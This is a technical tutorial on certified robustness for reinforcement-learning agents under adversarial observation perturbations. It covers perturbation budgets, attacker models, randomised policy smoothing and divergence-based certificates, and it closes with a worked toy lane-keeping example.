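# Provable worst-case guarantees for learned agents whose observations are perturbed

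## What a worst-case guarantee says: agent, attacker and the quantity bounded

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose actions by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible. Such agents play video games, steer robots and drive cars, choosing each action based on what their sensors report. These reports can be wrong because cameras have noise, GPS receivers drift, and somebody may tamper with a signal. A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that, for any observation errors up to a stated size, the agent will still earn at least a certain reward or stay out of certain dangerous states.

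### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the world is in a state s(t), which holds everything that bears on what happens next. For a pole balanced on a cart, that means the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The agent takes an action a(t) and receives a reward r(t), and the world moves to a new state s(t+1), possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on s(t) and a(t). The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps T under consideration is the horizon. Adding up the rewards gives the return:

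R = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … + γ^(T−1)·r(T−1)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, when all rewards count equally. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) set up their problem in essentially this form in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

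In the textbook setting, the agent reads the true state s(t) directly. A deployed agent reads an observation o(t) = s(t) + δ(t), where δ(t) is the observation perturbation. The policy computes its action from o(t), but the next state depends on that action and s(t). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) called this a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their example, a car with a faulty GPS reading hits a wall because it follows a route that would be safe only from the reported position.

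A single wrong action is often harmless, but each action changes the true state from which the next one starts, so errors can accumulate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a taxiing aircraft as a test case. The aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second, and a neural network estimates from camera images how far it is from the centreline and which way it points. Suppose the heading estimate is off by a constant one degree, and the controller steers until the estimate reads zero. The aircraft then moves sideways by about 9 centimetres every second, or more than 5 metres in a minute, even though the observation error never grows. Normally the distance estimate would reveal the drift and the controller would steer back. If an attacker can shift that estimate as well, the aircraft drifts further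 before the controller corrects it. The damage therefore depends on how fast errors enter compared with how fast feedback removes them, which can't be determined from a single step.

Even a perfectly trained agent can fail when its observations are perturbed. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the optimal policy for a small grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1. The policy was a lookup table and used no neural network. Without an attack, the agent reached the goal easily. When an attacker reported a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap.

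### Surviving an attack is not a proof

Attacking an agent and measuring its remaining return gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return, which can be much lower. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues studied two simulated legged robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. An earlier attack, considered strong, had brought the robots to a halt with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The new attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. Its perturbations made the robots run in the wrong direction and collect large negative returns, so an estimate of the worst case based on the earlier attack would have had the wrong sign. The new attacker also lowered the returns of agents that earlier methods had trained specifically to be robust.

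A certificate, by contrast, is a proved lower bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) and *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) both present certificates as a way to end the cycle in which each defence lasts only until a stronger attack appears.

The true worst case, W, is the lowest value that the quantity of interest takes over all permitted attackers, and L is the bound that a method computes. The method is sound if L never exceeds W. The bound is tight if L is close to W. Even a sound method can produce a vacuous bound, where L is no higher than a bound already known, such as zero for the final score of a game without negative scores.

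Soundness needs a mathematical proof. Tightness is harder to establish, because W is usually unknown. However, one can run an attack and record the agent's return A, which gives L ≤ W ≤ A. (If chance plays a part, L and A also carry some sampling error.) If L and A are equal, both equal W, and Wu and colleagues report no gap for some game-playing agents over a wide range of attack sizes. If L and A differ, the certificate may be loose or the attack may be weak. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacked their own certified agents and did much less damage than the certificate allowed for, but could not tell which explanation was correct.

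Kumar and colleagues call their bound "tight" in a second sense, because they can construct an environment and a policy for which an attacker can push the result down to the bound. Nobody can therefore improve the formula without using more information about the agent. For a particular agent, the bound may still be far below W.

A sound method must also be allowed to give no answer. The program alpha-beta-CROWN, which proves bounds on the outputs of neural networks, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it splits the input region into smaller and smaller pieces wherever its bounds are inconclusive. If time runs out before the bounds are conclusive, the program returns "unknown", even though the agent may be safe.

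### The perturbation and its budget

To be provable, a claim such as "the agent is robust to small errors" must specify the perturbation, the quantity being bounded, the horizon and the starting states. If the bound comes from random samples, the claim must also specify the confidence level.

Whether a perturbation counts as small usually depends on a norm, which combines the errors in an observation's components into a single size. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared errors, and the maximum norm is the largest single error. On images the difference is large. Kumar and colleagues give their Atari agents greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. Letting every pixel change by one grey level, or 1/255 of the range from black to white, allows a Euclidean norm of 84/255, or about 0.33. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.33 could instead change a single pixel by a third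 of the range. A guarantee for one norm must therefore be converted before it applies to another, which usually weakens it. Some claims don't use a norm. In the SA-MDP, for example, each state has a set of other states that the attacker may report in its place.

Then there is the question of how the budget runs over time. A per-step budget ε limits each perturbation separately, so that ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ ε at every step. This suits sensor errors with a known tolerance. A whole-episode budget B limits them jointly:

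√( ‖δ(0)‖² + ‖δ(1)‖² + … + ‖δ(T−1)‖² ) ≤ B

This suits an attacker who has to ration the tampering and will save it for the moments that matter. Kumar and colleagues point out that in Pong, those are the moments when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

For Euclidean norms the conversion takes one line. If each of the T perturbations has norm at most ε, each square is at most ε², the squares add up to at most T·ε², and the joint norm is at most

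B = √(T·ε²) = ε·√T

Wu and colleagues use this step to convert their per-step budget into a budget for the whole episode. With ε = 0.1 and T = 100, B is 1, so any certificate for a whole-episode budget of 1 also holds against every attacker who stays within 0.1 per step.

However, B = 1 also permits a single perturbation of size 1, ten times the per-step limit. The certificate must therefore hold against attackers that the per-step claim rules out, so its bound may be lower than necessary. The opposite conversion is worse. A per-step certificate for ε covers whole-episode budgets only up to B = ε, since the attacker may use the whole budget on one step. The same reasoning works for other norms. If the budget is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers, as in Li, Panda and Xiang, the conversion factor becomes T^(1/p), which is T for p = 1 and falls to 1 for the maximum norm.

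Agents that play from images usually choose each action from the last several frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame therefore affects several decisions, and the guarantee needs a rule about what the attacker may do to it. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker corrupt a frame only once, when it arrives, and the agent keeps the corrupted frame in memory. They reason that an attacker who can reach the sensor cannot necessarily reach the agent's memory. Under the alternative rule, the attacker corrupts the original frame again each time the agent uses it, and can present contradictory versions of the same moment.

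The choice of rule also changes the total perturbation allowed. With five frames per decision and a limit of ε on each corruption, the joint norm over T steps is at most ε·√T under the first rule but can approach ε·√(5T), more than twice as much, under the second. A budget reported for a frame-stacking agent is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states which rule it uses.

### What the attacker may know

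A worst-case attacker knows the policy, but attackers differ in whether they may also react to what has happened during the episode. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "sticky" observation errors, which depend on the current state and action by a fixed rule, from "non-sticky" ones, which may depend on the whole history. The attacker in the original SA-MDP follows a fixed rule of the sticky sort, while Kumar and colleagues let the attacker use all past states, actions and observations.

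An attacker can gain by reacting to the agent when randomness is involved. Suppose the agent adds random noise to each observation as a defence. Its actions then reveal something about the noise it has just drawn, and an attacker who watches them can choose the next perturbation to fit. Proofs borrowed from image classification assume that the perturbation does not depend on the noise, so they do not apply here. For this reason, Wu and colleagues state that one of their three certificates, the one for noise added along the whole trajectory, does not hold against an attacker who reacts, and that the other two do. Mu and colleagues later described the work as limited to attackers who do not adapt, without distinguishing between the certificates, so it is safer to check the individual theorem than another paper's summary of it.

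If the starting state, the policy and the dynamics are all known and involve no randomness, the attacker can calculate the whole episode in advance, so a plan fixed beforehand can do as much harm as one that reacts during the episode.

### Which number the guarantee bounds

Suppose an agent under the worst permitted attack scores 100 points in nine episodes out of ten and crashes with 0 points in the tenth. Its expected return is 90, its median return is 100, its minimum return is 0, and its probability of staying safe is 0.9. All four describe the agent correctly, but a certificate for one can look very good even when another is terrible.

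Kumar et al. and Mu et al. prove that the expected return, averaged over all randomness in the environment and the policy, is at least L against each permitted attacker. Wu et al. bound a percentile of the return, such as the median, and use a different method to bound the minimum return over all trajectories an attacker could cause. Wu et al. also prove a bound on the expected return, but consider it too loose to be useful in practice.

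Li, Panda and Xiang bound a quantity in between, a score that is lower when returns are less reliable. The score is (1/β)·log E[exp(β·R)] with β negative, and when β is close to zero it roughly equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance. At β = −0.01 the agent above would score about 84, compared with its mean of 90. The more negative β is, the more the rare crash lowers the score.

Safety claims often don't involve rewards. Lin and colleagues ask whether the system avoids a fixed set of failure states, such as collisions, at every moment up to the horizon, for every possible course of observation error and outside disturbances. In a deterministic system, the answer is yes or no. When the dynamics are random, the natural quantity is the lowest probability of staying safe that any permitted attacker can force.

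Kraske and colleagues instead fix the lowest acceptable value and search for the largest observation error the policy can tolerate before it falls short. Their errors are changes in the probabilities of each observation, but the same search works for other kinds of error. A larger error budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the worst-case value never rises as the budget grows, and bisection can approximate the largest tolerable budget.

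### Horizon, starting states and confidence

A bound covers only the number of steps for which it was proved, and that number can be small. Kumar and colleagues stop their game of Pong after the first point, about 100 steps in, and report that their certificates do not scale to the full game. Wu and colleagues find the absolute minimum with a search that runs for 200 steps on Atari games but only 10 on the pole-balancing task.

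Discounting helps a little by limiting how much later rewards can change the return. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, the rewards after step T change the return by at most γ^T·r_max/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and T = 500, that is about 0.66·r_max, while the whole return can reach 100·r_max. Without discounting, the effect of later rewards has no such limit.

The starting states a guarantee covers matter just as much. The absolute minimum of Wu and colleagues holds for one given starting state, and they warn against applying it to all of them. A bound on the return averaged over random starts can be high even when a few starts lead to very low returns. A claim that covers every start in a given region is stronger than either.

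Methods that estimate probabilities by simulation also need a confidence level. Kumar and colleagues run 10,000 episodes and state their bounds at 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that the simulated episodes were unrepresentative and the calculated bound is too high. Otherwise, the bound holds against all permitted attackers at once, so the 5% is not the share of attackers that succeed. For an average return, the correction for sampling error is the range of possible returns times √(ln(1/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of episodes and 1−α is the confidence. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the correction is about 1.2% of the range, which is rarely the main reason a bound is loose.

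Confidence falls when a certificate depends on many separate tests. The search by Wu and colleagues runs a new test at each state where an attack could change the action. If each test has confidence 1−α, their formula gives an overall confidence of (1−α)^N for N such states, which is 36% at α = 0.05 and N = 20. Keeping the overall confidence high requires a much smaller α for each test, and therefore more samples.

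Kumar and colleagues' claim for Pong covers games that end at the first point, with no discounting. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far and may corrupt each frame once, as it arrives, as long as the perturbations have a joint Euclidean norm of at most B over the episode. Under these conditions, the policy with its added noise wins on average at least a fraction L of the games, at 95% confidence. Omitting any part of this statement changes what has been proved.

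### Wrong observations and changed dynamics

Much of the work called "robust reinforcement learning" deals with uncertain transition probabilities rather than perturbed observations. In a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), the agent sees the true state, and the transition probabilities may take the worst values in a given set. This model suits a robot whose mass or limb length differs from the simulator's, as Zhang and colleagues explained in 2020. In the SA-MDP, the transition probabilities stay the same and only the agent's observation of the state is false. Partially observable models differ from both. In these, the agent receives noisy observations with fixed, known probabilities, which cannot represent an attacker who picks the most harmful error each time.

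The gap narrows, however, once the policy is fixed. Lin and colleagues combine the sensor, estimator and controller into a single closed loop, so the observation error enters the equations as another outside input, like wind or friction. They can then check a given policy with tools built for disturbances to the dynamics. Designing the best policy is harder because the standard theory assumes a controller that knows the true state.

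Three families of method produce certificates against false observations:

- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts, and then bounds how much a shift hidden under that noise can change the distribution of returns.
- The robust decision process treats the choice of false observation as a decision in its own right, and computes, working backwards from later steps to earlier ones, the lowest return that the attacker can force.
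- Reachability analysis encloses, step by step, all the states that the system could be in, and checks that none of them is unsafe.

The third family concerns which states the system could end in from a given set of starting states, the question posed in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021). *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains that computing this set exactly is intractable in general, so the methods compute a larger set that contains it. This keeps the methods sound but makes their bounds somewhat looser.

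Here, "certificate" means any proved lower bound, however obtained. Control engineers use the word more narrowly. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, it means a specially constructed function whose existence proves safety or stability.

### The test system

Published certificates differ in nearly all of these respects at once, which makes their numbers hard to compare. A system small enough for pencil and paper gets round this. Call it the test system. Its state x is a single number, say the distance of a vehicle from the middle of its lane, and it follows these rules:

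- Dynamics: x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t).
- Policy: a(t) = −0.5·o(t), so the agent tries to halve the distance it observes.
- Observation: o(t) = x(t) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ 0.1 at every step.
- Start: x(0) lies anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5].
- Safety: the system is safe while |x| ≤ 1.
- Reward: 1 for each safe step and 0 for any other, without discounting.

The policy is a neural network with a single weight. If the true distance is 0.40 and the observed distance is 0.50, the action is −0.25 instead of −0.20, and the vehicle ends up at 0.15 instead of 0.20. The observation error of 0.1 shifts the true state by 0.05, and the next step starts from that shifted state.

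The perturbation budget is ε = 0.1 per step. The perturbation has only one component, so all the usual norms agree, and the corresponding whole-episode budget is 0.1·√T, or about 0.32 for ten steps and 1 for a hundred. The attacker may react to everything that happens, but this gives no advantage if the system contains no randomness. For the same reason, the expected, median and minimum returns are equal for any given start and attack. They differ once a method adds noise to the observations. The return over T steps is the number of safe steps, between 0 and T, so a lower bound of 0 is vacuous and T is the highest any certificate could establish.

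## Bounding the return by adding noise to the observations

Randomised smoothing makes an agent easier to analyse by adding fresh Gaussian noise to each observation. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's perturbation, the noisy observations look much the same with and without the attack, so the agent's results can't differ much. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the neural network or the game, so it also works for large networks and image inputs.

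### Smoothing a single decision

The method comes from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard certificate in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x. The classifier then answers "cat" with some probability p. If an attacker adds a fixed perturbation δ of Euclidean norm B to x, the noisy image follows the same Gaussian distribution, except that its centre moves from x to x + δ.

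The proof uses no fact about the classifier except p, so it has to allow for every set of images that the classifier might call "cat". The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst such set: the noisy images that the attack makes relatively less likely. For two bell curves of equal width, the edge of this set is a flat plane at right angles to δ. Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and the problem shrinks to one dimension:

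P("cat" under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.9 and B = σ, the bound is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 0.61. "Cat" stays the most likely answer as long as the bound is above one half, which here means B < 1.28σ. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula.

### An attacker who reacts to the noise

One could stack an episode's T observations and treat them as a single large image. This works if the attacker fixes all T perturbations in advance, but not if the attacker reacts to earlier noise that the agent's actions have revealed.

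Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode. In a simple version, the attacker leaves the first observation alone, then shifts the second by +b if the first noise value was positive and by −b if it was negative. Without an attack, a plot of the total disturbance at step two against the total disturbance at step one shows one round cloud of points. Under the attack, the right half of the cloud moves up and the left half moves down. The result isn't a bell curve, and no single shift δ could produce it, so the proof for images no longer applies. The formula might still be true, but it needs a different proof.

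### The repaired proof

Kumar and colleagues describe an episode by its transcript, which contains all the states, observations and actions, plus the offset η(t) at each step. The offset is the sum of the perturbation δ(t) and the noise. Their theorem concerns any event whose occurrence can be determined from the transcript, such as "the agent wins" or "the return is at least 100". Let p be the probability of this event without an attack.

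The first step is to show that we only need to consider deterministic attackers, whose every perturbation is determined by the transcript so far. A randomized attacker behaves like a random choice among deterministic ones, and at least one of those does at least as much harm as the average.

The second step applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to whole transcripts. The lemma compares how likely a transcript is with and without the attack. Each likelihood is a long product, with factors for the responses of the environment and the agent and factors for the noise. Given the same history of states and offsets, the environment and the agent respond with the same probabilities in both cases, so their factors cancel. Only the noise factors remain, and the worst event consists of all transcripts for which

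Σ ( 2·η(t)·δ(t) − ‖δ(t)‖² ) ≤ c

for some constant c. This cancellation is why the theorem needs no information about the game.

An attacker with budget left over can enlarge the last perturbation, which moves the bell curve further from the worst event and can't help the agent, so we can assume the attacker uses the whole budget. If everything before the last two perturbations is held fixed, the remaining budget is a known number r, and the squares of their sizes add up to r². The probability of the worst event depends only on the total distance the bell curve has moved, which is r however the attacker divides or aims the two perturbations. A single perturbation of size r at the earlier of the two steps therefore gives the same probability. For example, perturbations of 0.3 and 0.4 can be replaced by one of 0.5. In the two-step episode above, +b and −b have the same size, so choosing between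 them gains the attacker nothing against the worst event.

Repeating this from the end of the episode to the beginning moves the whole budget B onto the first coordinate of the first observation. What remains is the one-dimensional problem from image classification, with the same answer:

P(event under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The bound now holds against an attacker who knows everything that has happened so far, including the noise already drawn.

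The best real attack does not necessarily come at the start. In Pong, an attacker who used the whole perturbation budget on the first frame would probably achieve nothing. The last step of the argument considers the worst possible event of probability p, and winning at Pong is much less sensitive to perturbation than that event.

Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing a one-step game. The agent earns a reward only if it takes the good action, which it does when the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that this happens with probability p without an attack. An attacker who raises the first coordinate by B cuts the probability of the reward to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

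### From noisy episodes to a bound on the return

The theorem is about events, while the usual goal is a bound on the expected return. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the agent with noise but without an attack for m episodes, and record the returns.
2. For each return level x, find the fraction of episodes that exceeded x, and subtract a margin for sampling error. Call the result p(x).
3. Replace each p(x) with Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − B/σ).
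4. Integrate over x. For returns that can't be negative, the mean equals the area under the curve of P(return > x), so this area is the certified mean.

Suppose a noisy agent scores 100 in 90% of episodes, 50 in 9% and 0 in 1%. Its mean score is 94.5. It scores at least 50 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.90. For B = σ, and ignoring sampling error, the certified lower bounds on these probabilities are 0.908 and 0.611. Reaching each level adds 50 points, so the certified lower bound on the mean is 50 × (0.908 + 0.611), or about 76.

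Sampling error matters more here than in an ordinary average. If an agent wins all of 10,000 noisy episodes, the 95% lower bound on its winning probability is 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.9997. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is about 3.43, the certified winning probability falls below one half once B exceeds 3.4σ, however good the agent is. Raising this limit to 4σ takes about 95,000 episodes without a loss, and raising it to 5σ takes about 10 million. Kumar and colleagues needed around 0.4 seconds per episode for one-round Pong on a single graphics card, so 10 million episodes would take about seven weeks.

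The bound also depends on the statistical method. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one margin that is valid for all return levels at once. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.0136, so even if every episode reaches the required return, p is only 0.986 and the bound drops below one half at B = 2.2σ. In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, the reward at each of the 200 steps is 0 or 1, and Kumar and colleagues estimated each step separately at 99.975% confidence. If every episode earns the reward at a given step, the bound for that step stays above one half until about B = 3.1σ. They report slightly better certificates with stepwise estimation.

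### Four tasks, and a longer game of Pong

Kumar and colleagues call the method policy smoothing and tested it on four tasks:

- Cartpole, where the agent sees four measurements per frame and uses the last five frames.
- Pong, stopped after the first point.
- Freeway, a road-crossing game for the Atari console, on its hard setting and stopped after 250 steps.
- Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has 999 steps to climb out of a valley. Its action is a continuous acceleration, so certificates that check whether the agent's choice from a short list stays the same can't be used.

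The Atari games carry out the agent's actions with some randomness. Without it, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly robust to false observations.

For comparison, they attacked ordinary agents that use no noise. Their attack uses its budget only when it can make the agent pick a much worse action, and it stops enlarging a perturbation as soon as the action changes. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the noisy agent's certified mean return was higher than the ordinary agent's measured mean return under this attack. This is strong evidence for smoothing, because the ordinary agent's worst-case mean can't be higher than its mean under any one attack. The noisy agent's worst case is therefore better, up to sampling error. They don't report this result for Freeway and Mountain Car.

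Part of the gap in Cartpole is there because the ordinary agent is weak. An agent that used only the latest frame was much harder to attack than one that used five. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the larger input, with 20 numbers instead of 4, makes the network more complex and so more vulnerable. One frame is enough to balance the pole, so a designer could gain some robustness by dropping the other four.

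On the full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points, the certified mean score was lower than the ordinary agent's score under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that the theorem must hold even for a game in which any perturbation damages all later rewards as much as possible. In Pong, little carries over from one round to the next except the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum. An attacker who wants to spoil every round needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

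Suppose a game has 25 rounds, the agent wins each with probability 0.9997 under noise, and B = 5σ, which is enough for a perturbation of size σ in every round. The theorem allows the full 5σ to count against each round, so it certifies that the agent wins only Φ(3.43 − 5), or about 6%, of the rounds. If the rounds were independent and the attacker had to decide in advance how to divide B among them, applying the same formula to each round would show a loss of little more than one round in 25. Using this tighter bound in practice would require proving how weakly the rounds are connected.

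### Other bounds from the same noisy episodes

Wu and colleagues proposed two bounds that also start from noisy episodes. In both, a per-step budget ε enters as ε·√T, the corresponding budget for the whole episode. Their bound on the mean return is

mean without attack − (R_max − R_min)·√(2/π)·ε·√T/σ

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns the game allows. For the agent that scores 0, 50 or 100, with ε·√T = σ, this gives 94.5 − 79.8, or about 15, compared with 76 from policy smoothing. The bound falls at the same rate for every agent, so it is vacuous beyond ε·√T = 1.25σ even for a perfect one. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies a straight-line bound with half this slope, because the bell curve is never higher than 0.40.

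The second bound concerns percentiles of the return. The p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without one, where p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε·√T/σ). If ε·√T = σ, then p′ is about 16% for the median. The example agent's 16th percentile without an attack is 100, so its median stays at 100 under any permitted attack. Its 10th percentile under attack is at least 50.

Wu and colleagues restrict these bounds to attackers who don't react, but the policy-smoothing theorem removes the restriction. Applying the upper version of the theorem, which has a plus sign in front of B/σ, to the event that the return is at most y gives exactly their percentile formula. The agent is also the same in both cases, since it acts on one noisy copy of each observation. The percentile bound and the weaker bound on the mean therefore also hold against attackers who react.

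The Atari experiments used 10,000 noisy episodes of 500 steps. With so many steps, the median bound can be computed only if ε is below about 0.15σ, because otherwise p′ is too small to estimate from the sample. In Pong, most agents coped only with noise between 0.01 and 0.03, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. The largest certifiable ε is then about 0.0046, little more than one grey level in a single pixel. In Freeway, some agents coped with noise of 1.0 or more, which raises the limit to about 0.15. More noise improved the certificates of agents whose training had already made them robust by other means, but barely improved those of ordinary agents.

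Mu and colleagues bound the mean return by limiting how far an attack can move the distribution of whole episodes. They measure this shift with an f-divergence, the average of f(q/p) over unattacked episodes, where q/p is an episode's probability under attack divided by its probability without one, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The perturbation budget limits the divergence, and the certificate is the lowest mean return among all distributions within this limit, including some that no attacker could produce. A standard duality argument turns the search over distributions into a search over two numbers. The method chooses these numbers using 1,000 episodes, then evaluates the bound on 10,000 new ones at 99% confidence. Any choice gives a valid bound, though a poor one makes it looser.

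They report higher certificates than policy smoothing in Cartpole and especially in Freeway, with the advantage shrinking as the noise grows. Apart from sampling error, however, no sound method that uses only the returns of noisy episodes can certify a higher mean than the policy-smoothing bounds imply. In the one-step game above, the reward can be made to fall gradually as the noisy coordinate rises, with steps chosen to match any distribution of returns. Raising the coordinate by B then lowers the probability of exceeding every return level to the policy-smoothing bound simultaneously. The reported gain presumably comes from how the two calculations handle a finite sample, since the comparison uses a limited number of return thresholds.

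By the same reasoning, these certificates hold against a reacting attacker when the noise is Gaussian and the budget is Euclidean, because a correctly computed divergence bound is never higher than the policy-smoothing bound, which holds against such an attacker. Mu and colleagues also say that the certificates hold, but their derivation simply places the whole perturbation at the first step, citing the earlier proof.

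Mu and colleagues also cover budgets in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute errors. Their printed formula for the divergence can't be right, because it gives 0.32 when the perturbation is zero. Li and colleagues prove a correct version, 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where ε is the budget for the whole episode. There is little reason to use it with Gaussian noise, because the Euclidean norm is never larger than the 1-norm and so the policy-smoothing theorem already applies. For an agent that wins with probability 0.9997 and a budget of σ, the theorem guarantees a winning probability of at least 0.99, while the 1-norm formula guarantees only 0.62.

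Another extension covers an attacker who changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. As a defense, the agent sometimes picks an action at random. The attacker's budget is the number of actions changed.

### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

Li and colleagues apply the divergence method to the risk-averse score from the first section, (1/β)·log E[exp(β·R)] with β negative. They replace the return with exp(β·R) and solve the same kind of two-number problem. Policy smoothing can also give such a bound directly. For the agent that scores 0, 50 or 100, the risk-averse score at β = −0.01 is about 93 without an attack. The lowered probabilities for B = σ give a bound of about 70, compared with a certified mean of 76.

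Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. Kumar and colleagues derived the first-step attack for Gaussian noise and Euclidean budgets, so the assumption needs separate justification in other settings. The policy-smoothing theorem justifies it for the 1-norm and the Euclidean norm, which Li and colleagues use in their experiments. However, they state their framework for all p-norms with finite p, and the assumption can fail when p is greater than 2. Suppose p = 4 and each observation is a single number. Sixteen perturbations of size ε/2 have a joint 4-norm of exactly ε but a Euclidean norm of 2ε. An attacker limited to the first step can only reach a Euclidean norm of ε, so the calculation would miss an attack twice as large in that norm.

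The experiments tested how cautious an agent should be during training to get a high certificate. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the mean return. The certificates rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The pattern was similar in Cartpole.

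A third task suggests why. A machine passes through ten levels of wear, and the agent can pay 2 to repair it early or 5 once it has broken down. The best policy is to repair the machine when its wear is above a certain level. A risk-averse agent sets this level lower, so when the machine needs a repair, a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make the agent skip it. An agent that is too cautious makes so many early repairs that the cost outweighs the benefit.

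In the Lunar Lander experiments, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.05, and the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. Even with perfect results in 10,000 episodes, policy smoothing certifies less than 1% at a budget of 0.3, or 6σ. At larger budgets, sampled returns can't support a certificate noticeably above the lowest possible return, so only comparisons at smaller budgets are informative about robustness.

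### What the noise costs

All these bounds start from the agent's performance with noise, which the noise itself can ruin. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) measured this loss in *Breaking the Barrier* for two common types of agent. A DQN agent estimates the value of each available action and picks the action with the highest value. A PPO agent learns its policy directly, and in these tests it controls a simulated walking or hopping robot. RADIAL, SGLD and WocaR are training methods meant to make agents robust. The table gives the normalised average reward without an attack, over three Atari games for DQN and two robots for PPO.

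| Agent | No noise | Noise added after training | Trained for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| RADIAL DQN | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Standard PPO | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| SGLD PPO | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| WocaR PPO | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The last column shows the paper's own agents, S-DQN and S-PPO. S-DQN leaves the trained value network unchanged and puts a second network in front of it, which learns to remove the noise and preserve the action values. S-PPO trains from the start on the median of the actions it would take under many noise values. Both had higher certified returns than the agents with noise added after training. Training for noise usually recovers the return lost to it, although WocaR PPO got worse.

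Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothed agents as adding noise only after training, but Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise. The middle column therefore probably exaggerates how much their version of policy smoothing hurts performance.

They also found that the usual attacks are misleadingly weak against smoothed agents. A standard attack lowered S-DQN's reward by 24% on average, while a version that accounts for the added noise lowered it by 62%. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 32 under the first attack and to 6.6 under the second. Some of the robustness that earlier papers measured in smoothed agents may therefore be due to weak attacks.

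Their bound on the return is the percentile formula again, so it holds against an attacker who reacts to the agent, but only if the agent acts on one noisy copy of each observation. When deployed, S-DQN takes a vote over many noisy copies. Each of the m copies contains the same perturbation, so the joint perturbation is √m times as large, and B/σ in the formula becomes √m·B/σ. With 100 copies, the certifiable budget shrinks by a factor of ten. Voting makes each action more stable, which helps certificates that follow the agent's actions one by one, but it removes most of the randomness that the bound on the total return depends on.

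### The test system

For the test system, take σ = 0.3, three times the largest observation error. The action becomes −0.5 times the sum of the true position, the error e(t) and the noise n(t), so the position follows

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.5·e(t) − 0.5·n(t)

Without an attack, the noise makes the position wander with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the edge of the safe region is almost six standard deviations away. The vehicle leaves the safe region in fewer than one in 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. 3,000 simulated episodes will therefore almost certainly include no failures, which gives p ≥ 0.999 at 95% confidence. The certificate has to cover every start in [−0.5, 0.5]. Starting further from the centre can only make staying safe less likely, and the two sides are mirror images, so starting every simulation at 0.5 is enough.

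The per-step budget of 0.1 corresponds to B = 0.1·√T, so B/σ = √T/3. With Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09, the certified probability of staying safe for all T steps is Φ(3.09 − √T/3):

| Steps T | B | B/σ | Certified probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 1.73 | 5.77 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 10.5 | nearly 0 |

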